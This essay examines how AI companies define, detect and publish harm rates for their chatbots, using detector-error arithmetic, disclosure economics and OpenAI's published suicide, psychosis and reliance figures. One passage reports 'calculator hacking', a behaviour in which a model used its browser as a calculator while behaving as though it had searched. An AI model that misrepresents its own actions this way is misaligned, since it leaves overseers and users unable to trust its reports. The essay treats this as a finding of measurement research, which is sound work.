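# When AI companies define, detect and report the harms of their own products

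## How a harm rate is produced, and how far it can move

Companies that run AI chatbots have begun to publish estimates of how often serious harm shows up in the use of their products, such as the share of users who show signs of suicidal intent or the number of replies that give dangerous help. They draw these estimates from deployment data, which are records of how people use a released AI system, especially their conversations with it. Outsiders rarely see those records, so the company that sells the product usually also decides what counts as a harm, builds the tool that looks for cases, and chooses which results to publish. Social media platforms have reported on themselves in a similar way for years, and drug companies have long counted the side effects in their own trials.

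OpenAI produced one of the best-known figures. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". OpenAI made the decisions behind this figure, although outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. It chose to measure suicidal intent, to count explicit signs but not hints, and to use people as the unit and a week as the period. It also built the system that searched the conversations and chose to release the result.

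### From conversations to a printed number

Measuring a harm rate starts with a harm taxonomy, a written list of harm categories with rules for what counts as a case of each. Nobody can compute a rate for a category that is missing from the list. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, New York Times) reported that when disturbing conversations began to spread in the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, so the company did not know how widespread the problem was.

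Each category then needs a definition, and small differences in wording change what the rate measures. OpenAI published a second suicide figure, 0.05% of messages, alongside the first. For users, the company counted explicit signs of planning or intent. For messages, it used a much broader test, counting explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent. OpenAI staff have since published a self-harm rate that counts unsafe replies by the model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found 3.7 such cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 Thinking. A user who discloses a suicide plan and receives a safe reply does not add to that rate.

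The next step is sampling. Williams and colleagues started with ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats (a mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history), corporate accounts, traffic from outside developers' software, and conversations with attached files. They acknowledge that their rates best represent the remaining conversations. People may well discuss suicide more or less often in the excluded chats, and nobody outside the company can check.

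*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing company Pinterest over-samples risky and widely seen posts, then gives each post less weight the more likely it was to be selected. For the same labelling budget, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of six to eleven without biasing the estimate.

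The company then applies the taxonomy to the sample using a detector, which can be a classifier, a language model with a prompt, human reviewers, or a mix. Williams and colleagues used one OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, to grade the replies of others. The choice of model affects how many violations the detector finds. When Dobi and colleagues compared language models with a single trained human reviewer in one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 percentage points fewer of the true violations than the reviewer did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4 points more.

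Many detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a case. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also more false ones. Companies adjust these thresholds over time. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that the classifier it uses to block content sometimes underestimated severity, and that it was tuning the thresholds. That classifier is used for blocking rather than measuring, but a company that counts cases with a similar classifier can change its count by adjusting the threshold.

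A harm rate's denominator can be users, messages, conversations, views or removed items. Pinterest uses views, so a post that a million people saw counts far more than one that nobody opened. Switching from messages to users can raise the share of false positives, because each message a user sends is another chance for a false flag. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, a typical user sends 50 messages a week, and a single flag is enough to count the user as a case. If the detector's mistakes are independent, it will wrongly count about 0.5% of harmless users each week. These errors alone would be more than three times OpenAI's suicide figure.

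The length of the time window can also change a rate. If 1,500 people in a fixed population of a million are cases each week, the monthly rate is 0.15% when they are the same people throughout and 0.6% when they are different people every week. Rates also drift over time. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 over a fortnight that began a week after its release. In earlier models, they found that the rate for a typical category changed more from week to week while one model was in service than it did from one model to the next, although changes to the system's instructions during those weeks make the comparison less clear. A company could therefore show or hide an improvement by choosing which fortnight to measure.

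Finally, the company decides what to publish. Pinterest has measured several kinds of harmful content daily for over a year, with confidence intervals, but it keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential, and its researchers publish ratios and relative changes instead. OpenAI published its levels but warned that they might change materially as its taxonomies and methods developed, and that later figures might not be comparable.

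### Three detectors, one truth

Four terms describe how well a company's published rate reflects what is going on. True prevalence is the share of items that a perfect judge would count as cases under a stated definition. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real cases that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real cases. Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse. A detector that flags only one case, correctly, and misses a thousand others has perfect precision but almost no sensitivity.

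Suppose 1,500 of a product's million weekly users are real cases, a true prevalence of 0.15%. Three different detectors each screen all million users.

| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real cases flagged | Non-cases flagged | Published rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 99.95% | 900 | 499 | 0.14% | 64% |
| B | 80% | 99.5% | 1,200 | 4,993 | 0.62% | 19% |
| C | 30% | 99.99% | 450 | 100 | 0.055% | 82% |

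The users are the same in every row, yet the highest published rate is eleven times the lowest. A company could defend any of these detectors in good faith. Detector B suits a team that wants to miss as few people at risk as possible. Detector C suits a team that wants few false alarms, perhaps because each flag sends an alert to a teenager's parents. Detector A produces the rate closest to the true one, but partly by luck, because the 600 real cases it misses are nearly offset by the 499 other people it wrongly flags.

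Detector B is so inaccurate, despite a specificity of 99.5%, because non-cases outnumber cases by more than 600 to one. It wrongly flags 0.5% of the non-cases, which is more than three times the number of real cases. Dobi and colleagues calculate the same effect for their own system, where a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong if the true rate is also 0.1%. Missed cases have a more limited effect, since a detector with 60% sensitivity and no false alarms still reports 60% of the true rate. But as a harm gets rarer, false alarms can far outnumber the real cases. Pinterest's team therefore treats a sudden rise in a rare category as suspect until someone has checked the posts behind it.

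So with rare harms, a careless detector often makes the company look worse than it is. Whether it does so in a given case depends on the balance between the two kinds of error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the break-even point, which in the terms used here is:

break-even rate = (1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

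The published rate is too high when the true rate is below the detector's break-even point, and too low when it is above. Detector B's break-even point is about 2.4%, so it overstates the rate of any harm rarer than that. Detector C's is about 0.014%, so it understates the rate of a harm that affects 0.15% of users.

False alarms also make changes in harm look smaller than they are. If the number of real cases doubled to 3,000, detector B's published rate would rise from 0.62% to 0.74%, an increase of about a fifth. If a new safety feature halved the number of cases instead, the rate would fall by only about a tenth. The company would get little credit for a real improvement, and readers would get little warning if the problem grew worse.

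### Correcting the count

Screening tests for disease make the same two kinds of mistake, and epidemiologists worked out a remedy decades ago. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and explained how to adjust it. Their reasoning starts from the fact that every published rate has two parts, the real cases that the detector caught and the non-cases that it flagged by mistake:

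published rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (published rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For detector B, the numerator is 0.00619 + 0.995 − 1 = 0.00119, and the denominator is 0.8 + 0.995 − 1 = 0.795. Dividing them gives 0.0015, or 0.15%. The calculation gives the same rate for detector A (0.00090 / 0.5995) and detector C (0.00045 / 0.2999). If each detector's sensitivity and specificity are known, correcting for them removes the whole elevenfold spread.

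People have to estimate sensitivity and specificity by checking a sample by hand, and when harms are rare, a tiny error in specificity ruins the result. Suppose detector B's specificity is really 99.4%. The same published rate of 0.62% now corrects to about 0.02%, less than a sixth of the earlier answer. At 99.3%, the formula gives a negative number of cases. A much larger error in sensitivity matters far less. If the true sensitivity is 70% rather than 80%, the corrected rate only moves from 0.15% to 0.17%.

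Distinguishing a specificity of 99.5% from 99.4% with any confidence takes about 20,000 hand-checked non-cases. Pinterest's team takes this into account when setting its checking budget, and applies the correction only when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. All three detectors in the example exceed that threshold.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) studies police crash reports that mention pregnancy, where the true rate is about one in a thousand. The paper calls the corrected count "meaningless" at that rate unless specificity is near-perfect. It therefore narrows the reports to a small subset in which real cases are common, and applies the correction only within that subset. This is a sensible design, but it provides no information about cases outside the subset.

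Low sensitivity causes a different failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied automated judges that check AI agents handling customer transactions. On one set of conversations, the judge flagged nothing, so no formula could recover the true rate. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative. This matters for public reporting because readers are likely to find a near-zero rate reassuring.

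Comparisons between models are even more prone to error. A company will often want to know whether its new model is safer than the old one, and it may reuse an earlier estimate of its detector's accuracy to save on labelling. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, a standard score of test quality called Youden's J. When Fiedler had a language model mark biology exam answers from two other models, the marker's J was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. With a difference like this, using one accuracy estimate for both models can produce a confident result that ranks them in the wrong order, as it did in one of Fiedler's comparisons. Chatbots also change how they write with every update, and users may change how they reply, so a detector that did well on older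 conversations may do worse on newer ones.

Even without the shortcut, the uncertainty can be wide. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) carried the uncertainty about its detector's error rates through to the final result. The corrected difference between two experimental conditions then ranged from −0.146 to +0.197, so the result did not show which condition had the higher rate.

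### When one company owns the taxonomy and the detector

These calculations assume that somebody knows which cases are real, and in practice human reviewers decide that by following the taxonomy. Lee and colleagues explicitly treat human judgement as the truth, and assume that reviewers either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disputes. When the reviewers work from the company's own rules, sensitivity and specificity measure how closely the detector follows those rules, and cannot reveal a harm that the rules leave out.

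If another 1,000 of the million users are thinking about suicide but only hint at it, a taxonomy limited to explicit signs counts them as non-cases. If detector A flags none of them, the company's reviewers will score that as 1,000 correct decisions. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the company's sensitivity and specificity, will still return about 0.15%. Reviewers who used a broader definition would count 2,500 cases, or 0.25%, and would put the same detector's sensitivity at 36% instead of 60%.

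The process can also make a detector increasingly likely to ignore whatever the written policy excludes. Dobi and colleagues report that when Pinterest's experts examine the labeller's false positives, they rarely find innocent posts. Most are close to the edge of the policy. The team treats them as measurement errors and uses them to tighten the prompt, which is right for a metric that is supposed to match the policy.

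If a company controls only the taxonomy or only the detector, outsiders can still check or challenge part of its work. When an independent body writes the taxonomy and the company builds the detector, reviewers can apply the independent definitions to a random sample and find what the detector missed. When the company writes the taxonomy and an outsider runs the detector, the outsider can at least report the rate honestly under the company's definitions, and critics can dispute those definitions, provided that the company has published them. When the company controls both, its definitions, labels and detector will tend to agree, so its accuracy scores can be high even if the taxonomy omits some harms.

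OpenAI's test results give some idea of how much safety tests can miss when they leave out a category of harm. In October 2025 the company added two categories, mental health and emotional reliance, to its standard safety tests, and ran the new tests on both the August version of its default model and the updated one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* reports that the August version scored 0.273 out of 1 on mental health and 0.507 on emotional reliance, while the update scored 0.926 and 0.976. The August version had scored higher, at 0.874, on self-harm intent, which the tests already covered. The tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so the low scores do not mean that most ordinary replies were bad. The high scores also call for caution, because language models graded the replies against OpenAI's own policies, according to the company's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*.

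Some researchers inside OpenAI have looked for gaps of this kind. Williams and colleagues treat "taxonomy coverage" as a separate question from whether a rate is accurate. Their main example is "calculator hacking", a behaviour that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. It later became one of their tracked categories, and by GPT-5.4 it occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, almost ten times the rate for unsafe self-harm replies. The team showed in retrospect that an automated audit would have caught it before release, but they call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

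*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search that did not start from a list of failures. Language models flagged conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then identified what the chatbot might have done wrong. Those conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The approach seems well suited to harms that upset people, but it is probably much weaker at detecting a chatbot that flatters someone deeper into a delusion, since that person may sound happier with every message.

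Dropping the written taxonomy does not fully remove the company's influence either. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, compared models from four AI companies and set aside OpenAI's categories because companies differ on what content is acceptable. They asked an OpenAI model to flag anything it considered misaligned, and conceded that it might be "marking its own homework". Their ranking almost perfectly matched one from a testing tool built by OpenAI's rival Anthropic across the 11 models both had covered, which is fairly strong evidence against gross favouritism. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but OpenAI had trained that judge too.

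## Why a company that measures itself may lean one way

A company that controls both the taxonomy and the detector could push its published rate up or down. Economists have studied such incentives for decades, mostly in sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. One of their best-known results is that, under certain conditions, these sellers will reveal everything, including the bad news, even if no law requires it.

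### When silence counts as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie, but may be vague or say nothing. If the seller promises "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty. Any seller with at least one apple therefore does better by giving the exact number.

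In what economists call unravelling, sellers with the best products disclose their quality, buyers think less of those who stay silent, and so the next best disclose too, and so on down to the bottom. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist whose customers will never buy again, and who is therefore most tempted to mislead them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide data but not falsify it. The buyer, with "extreme skepticism", assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

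If harm rates worked this way, the first company to publish a low rate of suicidal conversations would make rivals that hadn't published one look worse. The company with the next safest product would then publish its rate to avoid suspicion, and soon only the company with the most harmful product would not have published.

However, the argument works only if buyers can check the claims. In Grossman's example, a buyer can open a box and count the apples, but cannot easily verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world because it isn't clear what "best" means. A harm rate published without its definitions is hard to verify for the same reason, and users cannot read other people's conversations to check it. If two companies classify harms differently, the one with the safer product may have no way to prove it, so its rival loses little by staying silent.

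Buyers also need to know how much the seller is leaving out. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data and found that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A company that tracks twenty kinds of harm could likewise describe only the five that look best. Milgrom's buyer knows how many pieces of data exist and assumes that the unreported ones are no better than the worst one reported. People who read a company's blog post usually don't know how many categories it tracks.

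The most serious problem arises when the audience cannot tell whether the seller has measured anything. Milgrom acknowledged that his main result holds only if the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it would not hurt future earnings. As DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) explain in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, Dye showed that unravelling stops partway if the seller might have no information. Sellers with bad news stay silent, and buyers cannot distinguish them from sellers who have no information.

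Grossman's apples can show how much this matters. Suppose that every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that half of all sellers have never counted. A seller who has counted will stay silent if the box holds fewer than *x* apples, where *x* is the number that buyers expect to find in an unlabelled box. The unlabelled boxes are a mixture of uncounted boxes, which hold 50 apples on average, and counted boxes with fewer than *x*, which hold *x*/2 on average. Setting the average of this mixture equal to *x* gives:

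(0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (x/100) × (x/2)) / (0.5 + 0.5 × x/100) = x

The solution is about 41, so a seller who has counted and found only five apples can stay silent and sell the box as if it held 41. Even if 90% of sellers have counted, those with fewer than about 24 apples still gain by staying silent.

AI companies can benefit from the same doubt, because some really haven't looked for the harm in question. OpenAI, for example, hadn't looked for psychological distress in the spring of 2025. Outsiders can't tell such a company from one that has found a high rate and kept it private.

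Real audiences may also be more trusting than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player had private information and could disclose it to another or say nothing. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of harm reports get little such feedback, since they rarely learn the true rate of harm.

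### Designing a test that the product will pass

A company that measures itself also decides what to find out. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) studied this choice with the example of a prosecutor who designs an investigation and must report its full outcome to a judge. Their numbers also work for a company that wants a regulator to accept its product. Suppose the regulator thinks the product has a 30% chance of being safe and will accept it only if that chance is at least 50%. Without further evidence, the regulator will reject it.

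Imagine 1,000 products like this, of which 300 are safe and 700 are unsafe. If the company runs a test that is always accurate, only the 300 safe products pass, and the regulator accepts 30% of the total.

The company can do better with a test that passes all the safe products and some of the unsafe ones. If *u* unsafe products pass, the chance that a passing product is safe is 300 / (300 + *u*). The regulator will accept passing products as long as this is at least 0.5, so *u* can be as high as 300. The company therefore designs a test that passes 300 of the 700 unsafe products. The regulator accepts all 600 products that pass, so the company has doubled its success rate to 60% without making a false statement.

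No test could get a regulator who reasons this way to accept more products. At least half of the accepted products must be safe, and only 300 safe products exist, so the regulator will never accept more than 600. The regulator gains nothing from the company's test. Rejecting all 1,000 products would have been right in 700 cases. With the test, the regulator correctly accepts 300 products and correctly rejects 400, for the same total of 700.

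The company's test has a sensitivity of only 57%, meaning it misses 43% of unsafe products. Its specificity and precision are perfect, so the company could truthfully advertise that the test never raises a false alarm.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the regulator knows how the test works and that the company cannot distort or conceal the result. They give the example of clinical trials, where researchers have to register the design before enrolling anyone. If a company publishes a harm rate without its detector's error rates, the first assumption does not hold.

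Secrecy does not help the company against a fully rational regulator, though. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the company can never gain more under weaker commitments than it does in their model, because a rational regulator who can't see the test's design will allow for the possibility that the test is easy. But if the regulator wrongly believed that the test always revealed the truth, the company could pass all 1,000 products.

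DeMarzo and colleagues drop both assumptions. In their model, a seller chooses a test privately and can hide a bad result by claiming that the test produced none. They find that sellers are likely to favour simple pass/fail tests that are too easy to pass. The seller would like to set the pass mark at the value buyers assign to a product with no reported result, since the seller would hide any lower result anyway. In the apple example, if half of all tests produce no result, the seller would offer a certificate that the box holds more than 41 apples. Certified boxes would hold about 71 on average, but a buyer could not tell a box of 45 from a box of 95. A regulator could make the certificate more informative by requiring a higher pass mark.

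The same model also gives some grounds for optimism, because sellers in it prefer tests with less random error, and those who already have good news about their product may choose harder tests to set themselves apart.

### The cost of knowing

In the persuasion model, a company has no reason to test a product that people already accept. If the regulator starts out thinking the product is 60% likely to be safe, and would accept 50%, the company can only lose from a test that might push the figure below 50%. A chatbot already on sale with millions of users is in much the same position.

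*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines how disclosure rules affect a firm's decision to study its own product. Suppose the harm from a product is equally likely to be high or low. The firm earns 100 if buyers know the harm is low, 20 if they know it is high, and 50 if they know the firm has not studied the product. If the law requires disclosure, a firm that studies the product will earn 60 on average, so it will pay at most 10 for the study.

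If disclosure is voluntary, a firm with bad news can stay silent and appear not to have looked. Buyers will be a little suspicious of silence, so suppose a silent firm earns 45. A firm that looks now earns an average of 72.5, which is 27.5 more than if it doesn't look, so it will pay up to 27.5 for the same study. Compulsory disclosure therefore makes informed firms reveal more, but fewer firms will have information to reveal. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society.

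Lawsuits can discourage research in the same way. Polinsky and Shavell point out that firms can be liable for failing to disclose what they know, citing litigation over the painkiller Vioxx, Guidant's medical devices, Ford's cars and tobacco. Plaintiffs' lawyers and journalists cannot obtain a company's estimate of how many of its users become suicidal if the company has never made one. Critics of Meta's treatment of its internal research have raised a similar concern.

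It is hard to say how strong this effect is. The court cases show that damaging knowledge can later hurt a company, but they don't show how many other companies chose not to investigate, and a study that nobody ran leaves little evidence. The law also gives companies a reason to investigate, because courts can hold them responsible for dangers they should have known about.

A government could try to solve the problem by requiring the research as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that this would work if regulators knew exactly which studies to require, but in practice regulators' knowledge is limited. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic. A rule that required AI companies to measure suicidal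 intent would similarly leave them free to ignore delusions.

Making every study public can also backfire. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a regulator who has a higher safety standard than the company and must decide whether a product stays on the market. Suppose both believe the product is 85% likely to be safe. The regulator requires at least 80%, while the company would accept 50%. Another study might prove the product is dangerous, or it might produce weak evidence that lowers the chance of safety to 70%, which is too low for the regulator but enough for the company.

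A company may decide not to run a study if the regulator sees every result, because weak evidence of harm would end sales that the company considers justified. If it can run the study privately, it has much less to fear from weak evidence, and it will withdraw the product if the study reveals a serious danger. Herresthal finds that when the regulator is initially inclined to keep the product on the market, private testing can benefit both the company and the regulator if their standards are far apart. If their standards are close, the regulator does better when all testing is public.

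### Reasons to count accurately, or to count too much

Herresthal's company is willing to look for serious faults because it doesn't want to sell a product that fails its own standards, perhaps out of concern for its reputation or fear of lawsuits. AI companies have similar reasons to want accurate figures. Engineers can't tell whether a safety feature works if their detector misses most cases. So a company has a strong reason to measure harm well internally, but a weaker reason to publish everything it finds.

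The company's staff also know the product better than outsiders do, and can often analyse conversations lawfully under terms that users have accepted. An outside researcher would need permission and would have to protect the privacy of people discussing very distressing experiences. For many harms, there would probably be no figure if the company didn't produce one.

Some companies may benefit from a rate that is too high. A company that wants a new rule is in the same position as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who wants a conviction. It might favour a rule that smaller rivals would struggle to afford, or want to justify a restriction it already plans to impose on users. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a danger is serious, and will act if that chance reaches 50%. The study that best serves the company would flag every serious danger and three in seven of those that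 are not serious. Officials would then act 60% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow themselves apply their model to lobbying groups that choose which studies to fund. The example shows only that over-counting can benefit a company, not that any AI company has done it.

Reporting a lot of harm can also make a company look vigilant, especially when it has a solution to announce. OpenAI, for example, published its August model's poor mental health score alongside the update's much better one. An honest company would publish that comparison too, but admitting to a bad score is much easier after fixing the problem, and a worse old score makes the improvement look more impressive.

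### Bias that nobody chose

A published rate can also be inaccurate without anyone intending it. Psychologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many reasonable choices analysts make, such as which data to exclude and when to stop collecting it. A team that measures harm makes similar choices about its definitions, sample, threshold and time window. If it makes some of these choices after seeing the results, its expectations can affect the final figure.

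Suppose the true rate of some harm is 0.15%, and any reasonable analysis is equally likely to give 0.10% or 0.20%. If the first analysis gives 0.10%, the team publishes it. If it gives 0.20%, the team suspects a mistake, repeats the analysis with a different but equally reasonable threshold, and publishes the second result. The team will publish 0.10% three times out of four, and its average figure will be 0.125%, a sixth below the truth. If it makes up to five attempts, stopping when it gets 0.10%, the average falls to about 0.103%.

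The bias comes from checking high figures more carefully than low ones. Nobody on this team has acted dishonestly, and some of the repeat analyses may fix real errors. Pinterest's team has good reason to check sudden rises in rare categories, but a team that investigated every rise and no falls would gradually come to understate the harm. A team that worried more about missing people at risk might check falls more carefully than rises and overstate it.

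The taxonomy can also drift. Reviewers add the cases they come across and may never think of others, and if a company uses one taxonomy for both training and scoring, its model is likely to improve most on the harms already listed. Penalties for lying will not prevent any of this. Setting the definitions, threshold and time window before seeing the results would limit both drift and deliberate manipulation, but it would not reveal a missing category.

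### Telling the explanations apart

Each of these explanations predicts a different pattern in what companies publish and how their detectors fail.

| Explanation | What outsiders would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Unravelling | Companies publish bad rates as well as good ones, and few stay silent for long |
| Hidden results | Leaks or court documents reveal high rates that the company had measured but not published |
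| A test designed to reassure | The detector's flags are almost always right, but it misses many cases, and products only just meet the standard |
| Reluctance to look | The company has no category for a harm until a lawsuit or news story draws attention to it, or it stops a study after early signs of trouble |
| A test designed to alarm | The detector misses few cases but raises many false alarms, and the company uses the results to argue for a rule or restriction |
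| Unintended drift | Most corrections move the rate in the same direction, and the bias shrinks when the team fixes its methods in advance |

Some of these patterns have innocent explanations. A team might accept many missed cases to avoid false alarms, and a company might have no category for a harm because the harm is new. Detector errors are also hard to judge from outside, since finding missed cases means checking conversations the detector did not flag.

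It is easier to compare the figures a company chose to publish with those a court or regulator forced it to produce. If the company has been hiding bad results, the compulsory figures should look worse than the voluntary ones for the same product and period. If it has avoided looking for bad results, it may have no earlier figures to produce. Drift would affect both sets in much the same way, so someone else would have to repeat the measurement on the same conversations to detect it.

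## OpenAI's figures on suicide, psychosis and emotional reliance

OpenAI published its suicide estimate in October 2025, along with estimates for psychosis or mania and for emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It gave each estimate both as a share of weekly ChatGPT users and as a share of messages.

| Category | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% show possible signs of a related mental health emergency | 0.01%, on the same test |
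| Suicide | 0.15% give explicit indicators of potential planning or intent | 0.05% contain explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% show potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03%, on the same test |

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* turned these percentages into numbers of people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the rates came to about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy attachment, and 1.2 million whose conversations suggested suicidal plans. These groups overlap, because OpenAI found that some users showed several types of risk, so the combined total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to about 3 million.

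### What the rates count

OpenAI's tests for psychosis and emotional attachment were looser than its test for suicidal users, counting "possible" signs of an emergency and "potentially heightened" attachment. The matching rates of 0.15% therefore don't show that suicidal intent and emotional attachment are equally common. OpenAI wrote that its mental health taxonomy also covers less severe signs of psychosis, such as isolated delusions, but it published a rate only for emergencies. The 0.07% psychosis figure may therefore leave out users who hold one false belief but are otherwise well.

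For psychosis and attachment, the user and message rates use the same definition, so readers can compare them. If users with possible signs of psychosis or mania send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows those signs (0.01 / 0.07). Because OpenAI rounded its figures, the true share could be from about one in fifteen to one in four.

The same calculation isn't meaningful for suicide, where it gives one in three, because the message count uses a broader test than the user count and so probably includes many messages from people the user count leaves out. OpenAI did not publish the share of users who meet the broader test. It should be at least 0.15%, since anyone who states a plan also meets it, and it could be several times higher.

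None of the three rates measures how much harm ChatGPT causes, because many of these people would have been in distress anyway. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That estimate covers a whole year and includes thoughts that people never told a chatbot, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's figure, but it helps explain why many suicidal people would use a product with hundreds of millions of users. A safer model would not necessarily lower OpenAI's suicide figure, and might raise it if people confided in ChatGPT more. Emotional attachment is different because ChatGPT itself can create it, so changing the model could affect that rate directly.

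In a footnote, OpenAI explained that it had to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. Its example was a disease that affects one person in 10,000. OpenAI's published rate for messages that suggest psychosis or mania is also one in 10,000.

OpenAI did not publish its detector's sensitivity or specificity, so nobody outside the company can correct the rates for the detector's errors. Unless OpenAI had already adjusted its count, the detector wrongly flagged at most about 0.15% of users for suicidal intent, the total share it reported. Most of those flagged users could still be false alarms, or the detector could have missed more people than it found.

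### One set of rules for teaching and scoring

OpenAI describes a five-step process. It maps possible harms, begins to measure them, and asks outside mental health and safety experts to review its definitions and policies. It then retrains the model and changes the product to reduce unsafe outcomes. Finally, it measures again to see whether the changes worked, and repeats the process if necessary.

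Each of OpenAI's taxonomies describes what a sensitive conversation looks like and what the model should and shouldn't do in it. OpenAI says these guides help it teach the model and track its performance. So when OpenAI reports that a new model complies with "desired behavior" more often, it is partly reporting that the model has learned the rules OpenAI used to train it.

It makes sense for the company to train and grade its model by the same rules, because if the rules differed, a low score might only reflect that difference. But if the rules contain a mistake, the model can learn it and score higher as a result. For example, if a taxonomy treated giving out a hotline number as the ideal reply to someone in crisis, a model that always did so would score well even if hardly anyone called. Platformer points out that users can easily ignore such messages.

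One of OpenAI's examples of a good reply shows how outsiders may disagree with its rules. A user says they would rather talk to AI than to real people. The model encourages them to value human company, then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier or better. Casey Newton, who wrote the Platformer article, objected that this ending invites the user to keep chatting and to compliment the chatbot, though a grader using OpenAI's taxonomy would presumably give the reply full marks.

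Outside tests nevertheless suggest that the improvement was real. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that an MIT lab, which had earlier worked with OpenAI on a study of heavy users, found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises. In August 2026, the evaluation group Transluce found that recent models from several companies almost never endorsed or assisted suicide in simulated conversations. It scored the models on behaviours it had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. These results make it unlikely that OpenAI's models had merely learned to score well with OpenAI's graders, but tests on simulated users cannot measure how many real users are in distress.

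### Three measures of improvement

OpenAI supported its claim of progress with estimates from real traffic, ratings by clinicians, and automated tests. For the automated tests, it published the share of replies that complied with its rules. On mental health, for example, this was 27% for the old model and 92% for the new one. The table converts these scores into failure rates, so that all three measures show the reduction in bad replies.

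| | Real traffic | Clinicians' ratings | Automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | GPT-5, August 2025 version | GPT-4o | GPT-5, August 2025 version |
| Conversations | Sensitive conversations with real users | Conversations chosen to be challenging | More than 1,000 challenging conversations per category |
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 73% to 8%, or 89% fewer |
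| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 23% to 9%, or 61% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% to 3%, or 94% fewer |

The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. The gain over GPT-4o was the smallest in every category, although it should have been the largest if each model had been safer than the last. Perhaps the August version was worse than GPT-4o in these conversations, or perhaps the clinicians were harder to satisfy than OpenAI's graders. Clinicians' ratings of the August model or automated scores for GPT-4o could have shown which explanation was right, but OpenAI published neither.

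The figures for real traffic are the closest to what users experienced, but OpenAI did not say how often either model had replied badly to real users in distress. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The two reductions of 65% may also measure different things, because OpenAI credited the improvement on suicide to the new model and "additional safeguards", but the improvement on psychosis to the model update. The company had recently begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models and reminding people to take breaks.

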